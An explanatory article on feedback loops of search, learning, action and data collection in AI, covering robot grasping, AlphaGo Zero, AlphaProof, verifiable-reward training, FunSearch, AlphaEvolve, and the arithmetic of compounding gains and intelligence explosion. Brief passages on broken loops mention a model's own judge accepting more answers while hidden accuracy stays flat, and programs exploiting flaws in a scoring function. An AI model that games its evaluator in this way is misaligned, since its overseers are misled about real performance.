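# Closed feedback loops of search, learning, action and data collection in AI progress

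## What a closed loop is and when its gains compound

A closed feedback loop is a process whose results feed into its next round without a person having to transfer them. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems search for a promising answer or move, act on it, collect data on what happened and learn from those data, and the improved system then starts the next round. Examples include game-playing programs, robots that practise a skill and laboratories that choose their own experiments. AI companies also use their current models to help build the next ones, which is a much larger and slower loop. How fast AI progresses depends partly on whether the gains in such loops build on one another or die away.

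The terms "closed loop" and "open loop" come from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter of an online textbook on feedback, calls a system closed-loop when its parts connect in a cycle and open-loop when something breaks that connection. A thermostat is closed-loop because it reads the temperature and switches the heating, which changes the next reading. A heater on a timer is open-loop because it runs for its hour however hot the room gets. A thermostat corrects the temperature but doesn't get better at this with use. For a loop to improve, learning must also change whatever makes its decisions.

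### One round of a grasping robot

An older Google project shows all four stages at a small scale. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used seven robot arms to pick up objects, each with a two-fingered gripper and a camera over its shoulder. A neural network took in a camera image and a possible gripper movement, then estimated how well the attempt would go if the gripper made that movement.

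During search, the program uses the current network and the image to score 64 random movements. It keeps the best six, draws 64 more that resemble them, and sends the best movement to the arm. During action, the arm carries out that movement. The camera then takes a new picture and the search starts again, for up to 20 steps. Data collection begins when the attempt ends. The system checks whether the gripper is holding something above a set height, scores the attempt 1 or 0, and stores the images, movements and score in a database. Learning uses that database to adjust the network so that its estimates fit the recorded outcomes better. The search then uses the new network, so the next attempts go differently and the database starts to fill with the new version's mistakes instead of the old one's.

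Over several weeks the seven arms made more than 580,000 attempts. The final system succeeded in 96 per cent of grasps on objects that had not appeared in training. A large pile of old data did a good part of the work: training on stored attempts alone already beat strong earlier methods. It took a moderate number of fresh attempts, made with the current network, to reach 96 per cent, and this last step is the part that needed a loop. (When Kalashnikov and colleagues write "closed-loop", they mean something smaller, namely that the arm looks again during a grasp and corrects itself.)

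The robot example also illustrates four terms. A policy is the part of a system that chooses what to do next, here the network together with the search over movements. An evaluator is whatever scores the result. The robot's evaluator checked the gripper's height and contents; in other loops, the evaluator is the rules of a game, a proof checker, a set of software tests or a person. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a network, here over 1.2 million, in many small steps. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and training makes it more likely to choose those that scored well, so nobody has to demonstrate a correct grasp.

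The main alternative for robots is to copy recorded human demonstrations. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that if the gripper drifts slightly into a position no demonstration covers, the policy may have no good move available, and small errors accumulate. A robot that learns from its own attempts collects data in the positions its errors lead to.

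Few of these loops run entirely without people. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and distinguished three degrees of closure: a person reviews every change, a person only audits the outcomes of automatic scoring and decides what to release, or no one reviews anything. Nearly all the work they found is in the second category, where the loop runs without a person until the audit and release decision.

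### Three grades of improvement

People use "self-improving" for three quite different things.

One is repeated optimisation, which means running a search many times against the same score and keeping the best answer. The robot's draw of 64 movements is an example. The sampling routine stays the same however many movements it draws.

Another is a system that, like the grasping network, gets better at its task because it keeps what it has learned. Its gains can carry forward, since a better grasper collects data from different and perhaps more useful attempts. But engineers had fixed how the network learned, including the score of 1 or 0 and the rule for adjusting the network, and this stayed the same through half a million grasps.

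The last is a system that gets better at improving itself, and only this is recursive. Luo and colleagues separate it from the others with the example of a robot that loses points whenever an object slips. Training under a fixed slip penalty improves the robot's grasps. Revising the penalty changes how the robot learns, which no amount of training under the old penalty does. This still isn't recursion if an engineer or a fixed search program makes the revision, because the reviser is no better at revising afterwards. Recursion requires that lessons from earlier revisions make the next revision better, and that the improved reviser then helps to improve itself.

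This matches the original use of the term. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces recursive self-improvement to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined it in the 2000s as self-improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve. Usage has since loosened. Some authors apply the phrase to any technology that contributes to its own progress, and others reserve it for full automation.

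A rising score doesn't show which of these cases applies. The later version of an improver usually works on a better starting system than the earlier version did, and often after many more tries, so its products would look better even if it had learned nothing about improving. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) describe a swap test that avoids this problem by giving both improvers the same starting system and the same budget, then comparing what they produce. They read 114 studies of self-improving systems. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared the two improvers from an identical start at an equal budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states the requirement in terms of work: a successor should achieve a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its producer needed, or a larger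 improvement with the same resources.

Systems that rewrite themselves don't always get better at their tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested 24 self-modified versions of research agents (programs that carry out data-driven scientific work) on 20 new tasks. Their overall results ranged from 3.34 per cent worse than the starting version to 2.62 per cent better, and half of the versions got worse. Every one of them did worse on at least eight tasks. One agent system improved in all six of its versions, by up to 2.24 per cent, so self-modification can help, but the gains were small. For robots, Luo and colleagues found no study that had isolated a gain due to recursion. Many systems can now edit themselves, but there is little good evidence that they get better at it with practice.

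### The arithmetic of compounding

Whether gains compound depends mostly on the loop gain, g, which is the further improvement that one unit of improvement produces in the next round. An initial gain of 1 leads to a gain of g in the next round, g² in the round after that, and so on. If g is below one, the total approaches a fixed value, S. Everything after the first gain is the same series multiplied by g, so S = 1 + gS, which gives S = 1/(1 − g). With a loop gain of 0.5, the total approaches twice the original improvement.

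| Loop gain g | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

(The initial gain counts as the first round.)

If each round's gain is 0.9 times the last, the total levels off, whereas at 1.1 times it grows without limit. Yet after five rounds the totals are 4.1 and 6.1, and noisy measurements would make the two loops hard to tell apart. Burtsev (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a fuller model in which a loop that has just crossed the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration.

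The table assumes that g never changes, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that g starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round as the easy improvements run out. The gains grow at first, level off when g reaches one, and then shrink, for a total of about 8.4. Someone watching only the first few rounds would correctly conclude that the gains were compounding. In Burtsev's model, too, amplification can be strong but temporary, because rising difficulty eventually overtakes the feedback.

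Fast progress also doesn't show that g exceeds one, because the series counts only what an improvement adds through the loop. A company that doubles its research staff may progress much faster while its loop gain stays at 0.5. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues roughly calculated that the loop for AI research as a whole was too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power, though they thought it was getting stronger.

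Shortening the cycle time, which is the time from an improvement to the moment it helps produce the next one, makes gains arrive sooner but can't turn a fading loop into a growing one if g stays the same. If g is 0.5, halving the cycle time still gives a total of 2, in half the time. If g is 1.1, year-long rounds give a total of 6.1 after five years, while half-year rounds give 15.9 because ten rounds fit in the same period. The gain per round then grows by 21 per cent a year instead of 10. Shortening the cycle may also change g. A team that halves the round by collecting half the data has probably lowered g as well.

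A long cycle also limits what extra effort can achieve. In Burtsev's model, once research within each cycle is fast enough, the pace of progress depends on the wait for the improved successor. Gains then multiply by roughly g per cycle, no matter how many researchers or chips a company adds.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The best-known argument that such a loop would run away dates from 1965, though citations often give 1966. The mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he concluded that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow (Good, 1966, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*). He argued that the first ultraintelligent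 machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

Even if every machine can design a better one, the explosion in Good's last step does not necessarily follow. If the first redesign brings an improvement of 1, the next one half as much, the one after that a quarter, and so on, then each machine is better than the one before it, as Good says, but the total improvement never passes 2. For an explosion, the designers' skill has to grow fast enough to keep up with the growing difficulty of the next improvement. Good assumes this without arguing for it. Cunningham and colleagues also note that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can prevent the explosion even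 after machines take over the research.

Difficulty does tend to rise. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on progress beyond human-level AI, cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues also give what seems to be the best reply in Good's defense. Training more human researchers takes years and costs a great deal, whereas a company with capable artificial researchers could probably run about 20 times as many copies within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. As they acknowledge, this reply applies only to the thinking, because the copies would still need to run experiments. Good may turn out to be right about the explosion, but that depends on the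 size of g, which doesn't follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### Where a loop can break

The score can be wrong. An automatic check on a grasp can pass a faulty movement if its sensors miss the fault, and learning then strengthens that movement. This can go unnoticed for a long time. In their audit, Chen and colleagues mention a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on a hidden test stayed flat.

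The new data can be too similar to the data the system already has. A robot that keeps repeating the grasps it already does well fills its database with near copies, and the network learns almost nothing from them. According to Luo and colleagues, extra data that robots collect on their own often bring modest gains that level off, and sometimes performance gets worse.

One slow stage can hold back all the others. If a round takes 20 days, with 16 for practice on the robots, three for training and one for testing, making training ten times faster shortens the round only to 17.3 days. Genewein and colleagues expect a similar limit in AI research, because even artificial researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

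Gains may also fail to compound because an input runs short. Seven robot arms can make only so many attempts in a day, however good the network becomes, and practice wears out the grippers. Larger loops need chips and electricity, and improving the algorithm doesn't add chip factories or power stations.

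## Search and learning in games, proofs and reasoning tasks

Board games avoid most of these problems. The rules determine who won, a computer can play thousands of games in parallel, and nothing wears out. The best-known example of such a loop is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind (2017) built to play Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first learned from thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

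### One round of AlphaGo Zero

A single neural network takes a position, s, and outputs a policy, p, which gives a probability for every move, and a forecast of the result, v. The forecast is close to 1 if the player to move should win and close to −1 if that player should lose.

The program could simply play the most probable move, but it plays far better if it looks ahead. It does this with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, allowed 1,600 simulated continuations per move, or about 0.4 seconds of thinking. At each step of a continuation the search picks the move, a, with the highest Q + U. Q is the average forecast for the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus for moves the search has neglected:

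U(s, a) = k · P(s, a) · √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages for the moves that led there. At first the search mostly tries the moves the network rated most probable. But a move that keeps leading to good positions accumulates visits, even if the network gave it a low probability. The visit counts therefore yield a second set of move probabilities, π, which is usually much better than p.

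The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. It stores s, π and z for every position. Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here (z − v)² is the squared error of the forecast. The expression −πᵀ log p multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, sums the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. If the search gives a move 0.8, that move adds 1.84 to the loss when the network gives it 0.1, but only 0.18 when the network gives it 0.8. The last term, with c set at 0.0001, penalises large values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers, which discourages the network from memorising particular games.

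The retrained network started the next search from better suggestions, so the same 1,600 simulations found better moves, which the network then learned to imitate. To keep bad updates out of the loop, each new version played 400 games against the current best version and replaced it in generating training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

The first full run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. At 25,000 games per batch, that is roughly 196 batches, or one every 22 minutes. Very few loops in this field have had cycles nearly as short.

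### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same algorithm in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, and their first version appeared in print before AlphaGo Zero. They called it expert iteration. The slow tree search is the expert and the fast network is its apprentice. They tested it on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite edges of a board, and their experiments separate the two halves of the loop more clearly than the Go work does.

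Imitating a search only brings a network up to the level of that search. A network trained to imitate an ordinary tree search won 87 of 162 games against it, which is about even. For the loop to work, the network must also improve the search. When Anthony and colleagues used the trained network to guide the search, the guided version won 97 per cent of games against the unguided one. By comparison, doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier networks that used it.

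Their final program won 75.3 per cent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

### Why it needed no human games, and why it levelled off

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human data for three reasons. First, it had the exact rules of the game, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves and score any finished game without error. Second, practice required only computing time. It played 4.9 million games in three days, whereas the seven robot arms described earlier needed weeks for 580,000 grasps. Third, it played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did and the results stayed informative. A beginner who only plays a champion loses every game and can't tell the better losing moves from the worse ones.

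Human games might even have held the self-taught program back. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained the same kind of network on expert games. This network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within its first day of training. The self-taught program had some built-in knowledge besides the rules, such as the board's grid shape and the fact that rotating a position doesn't change its value. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go.

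A second run of AlphaGo Zero used a network with twice as many layers and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives the ratings on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | 3,739 |
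| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero improved quickly at first and then slowly. Its first training run passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, but its second ended only 327 Elo points above AlphaGo Master after more than a month. Anthony and colleagues' account of learning speed may explain the slowdown. In each round, the apprentice network can't gain more than the gap between itself and the search-based expert, and it gains less if it copies the expert imperfectly.

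After 40 days, search still added 2,130 Elo points to the network's own rating. The search was therefore probably still finding better moves for the network to learn from. The more likely limit was the network's capacity to learn them, since it has to estimate in a single pass what the search works out in hundreds of steps. An experiment by Silver and colleagues supports this. They kept a set of self-play games fixed and changed only the network's design. A better type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The loop could not have made either change, because self-play adjusted only the network's weights.

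### AlphaProof and the supply of problems

Mathematics also has exact rules when it is written in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving theorems in Lean much like a board game. A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the network learns to predict how many steps remain as well as to suggest the next one. The tree search works much as in AlphaGo Zero, except that a goal can split into several parts that all need proofs, and the search starts with the part that looks hardest.

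In Go, every game starts from an empty board, and self-play provides an opponent that sets the difficulty. Mathematics has no opponent, so a theorem prover needs a stock of problems, and people had written few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues therefore used a language model to translate about one million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each. Many translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tried either to prove or to disprove each statement, and Lean checked the outcome. A mistranslated problem still has a definite answer (usually "false"), so translation errors didn't make the score wrong.

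The translator was trained in its own small loop. It began with about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. It then produced new translations of problems whose correct Lean form was known, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove each translation equivalent to the known form. Successful translations were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

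Another program chose which problems to attempt. It favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only on some attempts, and it dropped those that AlphaProof had mastered. This selection served roughly the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in a game. The network learned only from attempts that ended in a verified proof or disproof.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started without human examples, AlphaProof began with a network trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) from code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. The main loop took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Translating the problems for that loop took more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

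When ordinary search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof ran the whole loop again on that problem alone. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of it, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof practised on these and the original, and each variant it solved changed the network slightly. The table shows the gains from extra computation on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. None of these problems were used in training, and the IMO set excludes geometry.

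| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The first increase in search was 360-fold and improved results by 10 to 12 percentage points. Practice on variants improved them much further, but used a thousand times as much compute as the longer search. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after two to three days of practice on each, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Experts had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

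Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. AlphaProof also did worse in combinatorics on past IMO problems, solving 20.3 per cent against 75.7 per cent in number theory. Combinatorics may simply be harder for AlphaProof, but it may also have had less good material to practise on, because the translator got only 33.3 per cent of combinatorics test problems right, against 76.9 per cent in number theory.

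Hubert and colleagues described research mathematics as a considerable further step, since it requires new concepts as well as proofs. AI systems took much of that step within a year. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026. AI systems proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. An OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, with a machine-checked proof in Lean, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Their list also includes a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in one batch. Contest problems are no longer a useful measure of what AI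 can do in mathematics. It's hard to know how much of this progress came from loops like AlphaProof's, because the companies' models combine many kinds of training.

### Language models that learn from checkable answers

Most recent reasoning models are trained with a simpler loop, without tree search, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model writes several complete solutions to a problem, and a program checks each final answer against a known one or, for code, runs tests. The reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the model to raise its average reward, which in practice makes correct solutions more probable and incorrect ones less so.

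This only works if the solutions differ in quality. If all eight attempts at a problem succeed, or all eight fail, nothing distinguishes a better attempt from a worse one. People can supply suitable problems for a while, but those problems will become too easy as the model improves.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had the model write its own puzzles. The model proposes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to obtain the output. Each puzzle hides one of these three parts, and the same model then tries to predict the output, find an input that gives this output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python checks the answer, and the reward for solving is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for proposing depends on r̄, the model's average success rate over several attempts at the puzzle. It is 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise, which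 pushes the model towards puzzles it can barely solve. For example, proposing a puzzle earns 0.875 if the model solves it in one attempt out of eight, but only 0.125 if it solves it in seven out of eight.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input. Their 7-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 10.2 points across standard coding and mathematics tests, and by 15.2 points in mathematics, although this training used only code puzzles. Its average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size trained on human-written problems. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage, because the starting model had already been trained on a vast amount of human text and code.

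The gains also depended heavily on the size of the starting model. The 3-billion-parameter version gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion version 13.2. On puzzles like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps despite an unlimited supply of new problems, while the larger two kept improving.

R-Zero splits the work between two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, which train in turn. According to the technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, the challenger gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time. The solver's results vary most at that point, because a result that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has variance q(1 − q), which peaks at one half. A 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. After several rounds, however, the answers it trained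 on got worse and its scores fell. Absolute Zero gets its answer key by running code, whereas R-Zero relies on labels that the model produces, and training on wrong labels can lead the model to produce more of them.

### Does this training create abilities?

A loop that only makes a model better at what it can already do will eventually stop producing gains, while one that adds new abilities might continue. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known argument that current training only improves existing abilities, and several of its researchers also worked on Absolute Zero. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook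 them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises the success rate on A to 90 per cent and lowers the rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

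Yue and colleagues saw this pattern as training went on. In one run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while pass@256 steadily fell. On a set of hard contest problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because a manual check of 25 difficult problems that the base model had answered correctly at least once found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. Making the trained model's output more random didn't close the gap with the base model. Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve.

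Training on checkable answers fits expert iteration rather well. The expert is effectively the model plus many attempts and a checker that picks out a correct one, so its score is pass@k. The apprentice is the model answering once, and its score is pass@1. AlphaGo Zero kept improving because each better network also made a better expert. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the expert got slightly worse each time the apprentice improved, and a loop like that can't go beyond what the base model could already reach. It still has a lot of room to improve within that limit, because the six algorithms they compared all ended more than 40 percentage points short of the base model's pass@256.

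I think the distinction between new abilities and better use of old ones matters less for long tasks than it first appears to.

If a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about one time in three. Becoming more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do therefore lets the model finish proofs that it almost never finished before, and those proofs can become training data for the next round.

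There is also direct evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result, and some of the runs they tested were short. One coding model had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Nvidia researchers replied later in 2025 with ProRL, a run of more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on a planned progression of problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

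AlphaProof offers perhaps the best evidence that a loop can extend the range of problems a system can solve. Its main loop ran for about a million training steps on 80 million problems, using tree search to find proofs that the network alone would have missed. The final version solved about 30 per cent of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations. Hubert and colleagues found that earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

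The new theorems of 2026 don't settle the dispute over whether training gives a model new abilities. A proof can be new to mathematics even if the base model would have found it in a few hundred attempts. Checking this requires giving the base model the same problems, the same checker and the same total computation, and few laboratories publish that comparison for their largest models. On the present evidence, short training runs on a fixed set of problems mostly bring out abilities the base model already has, while long runs with search and a steady supply of harder problems can add new ones.

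## Program search against an automatic score

AlphaProof's loop improves a neural network. Another kind of loop leaves the network as it is and improves programs. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, works in this way, and so does its successor AlphaEvolve. The procedure has seven steps:

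1. A person writes a starting program, marks the part that may change, and writes a function that scores the results.
2. The system puts the starting program and its score into an archive.
3. It picks one or more parents from the archive, usually programs with high scores.
4. It gives the parents' code to a language model, which writes a changed version.
5. It runs the new version and calculates its score.
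6. It adds the new version to the archive if it works, and discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output.
7. It returns to step 3 until the budget runs out.

A simple example is bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the program must fit them into as few equal-sized bins as possible. A common rule, called best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from this rule and changed only the function that ranks the bins. Many of the rules it found use the fullest bin only if the item would almost fill it, and otherwise leave a gap large enough for a later item. With 100,000 simulated items, best fit used 3.79 per cent more bins than the theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03 per cent more.

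The language model in FunSearch doesn't learn during the search, so any improvement in its proposals comes from seeing better examples in later rounds. This makes FunSearch a case of repeated optimisation.

### How the archive keeps its variety

A search that always edits its best program can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even though edits to a weaker design might eventually have produced a better program. FunSearch therefore divides its archive into separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

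Within an island, FunSearch groups the programs that get identical scores on every test input. It first picks a group and then a program from that group, so a hundred near-copies of one program can't crowd out the rest. The probability of picking group i is

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T, the temperature, sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 10 and 12, the better one is 7.4 times as likely to be picked when T is 1, but only 1.6 times as likely when T is 4. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up and periodically resets it, so the search alternates between exploring widely and refining its best programs.

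AlphaEvolve combines islands with a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the types can depend on traits such as length and complexity. The method can then keep the best long program even if shorter ones score higher. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) found that results got much worse on both problems they tried when they gave the language model the same starting program every time instead of earlier successes from the archive.

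### Why the score has to be cheap and exact

Most proposed changes fail, so the method has to test many. In its best-known result, FunSearch looked for large cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. It found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found it. The experiments used about a million samples from the language model and typically ran 150 evaluators in parallel. At one second per program, 150 evaluators can score a million programs in under two hours. At 20 minutes per program, roughly the limit for FunSearch, they would take three months, and if each score required a day-long laboratory experiment, they would take 18 years.

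AlphaEvolve uses stronger language models and gives them more information, so it needs only thousands of samples. It can therefore spend about 100 computing hours scoring a single program. To save time, it tests programs in stages and runs the longer tests only on programs that pass a quick one.

The score must be exact because picking the best of many noisy scores partly means picking the luckiest. If a search produces 1,000 equally good programs and measures each with a typical error of 2 points, the top program will look about 6.5 points better than it is. Exact scoring avoids this problem, though a program can still exploit a mistake in the scoring function.

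The score should also show which failures came closest. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because it was unclear how to give partial credit for an unfinished proof. (AlphaProof gets around this by learning to predict how many steps remain.)

Writing a good scoring function can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. FunSearch's results also depended partly on a constraint that people added. The largest cap sets grow with dimension, and FunSearch's first search raised the lower bound on their growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the program it had written, restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and reached 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after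 they restricted the search.

### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

FunSearch could change a single function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file. AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, where it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. The method doesn't depend on Google's models, since the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

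Google's data centres face a bin-packing problem. Each computing job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for assigning jobs, scoring candidates with a simulator based on past workloads. The new rule beat the existing one on recent workloads that hadn't been used in the search, and Google then introduced it across all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing power, and had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

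AlphaEvolve also worked on a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and its speed depends on the size of the tiles, so AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing them. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them, and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

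A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes 19 per cent less time, so if this shortened training by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

Google has since come to rely on AlphaEvolve much more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for managing a cache (fast temporary storage) in two days, work that had previously taken people months. In July 2026 Google made it available to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

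### What a one per cent saving adds to a loop

Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so Gemini helped train its successors by proposing the faster kernel. This is a feedback loop, but a very weak one.

If Google used all the recovered computing power for training, this and the faster kernel would let the same machines do about 1.7 per cent more training. Suppose, rather generously, that 1.7 per cent more computing power makes the next round of discoveries 1.7 per cent larger. A round that would have saved 1.7 per cent would then save about 1.73 per cent. The loop gain through computing power is therefore about 0.017, and feedback adds practically nothing to the original saving.

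A one-off saving also doesn't make later progress faster. If the efficiency of training doubled every year, a saving of 1 per cent would be worth about five days of progress. It would take 69 such savings to halve the training time. Novikov and colleagues estimate that improvements take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. At one saving every three months, halving the training time would take about 17 years.

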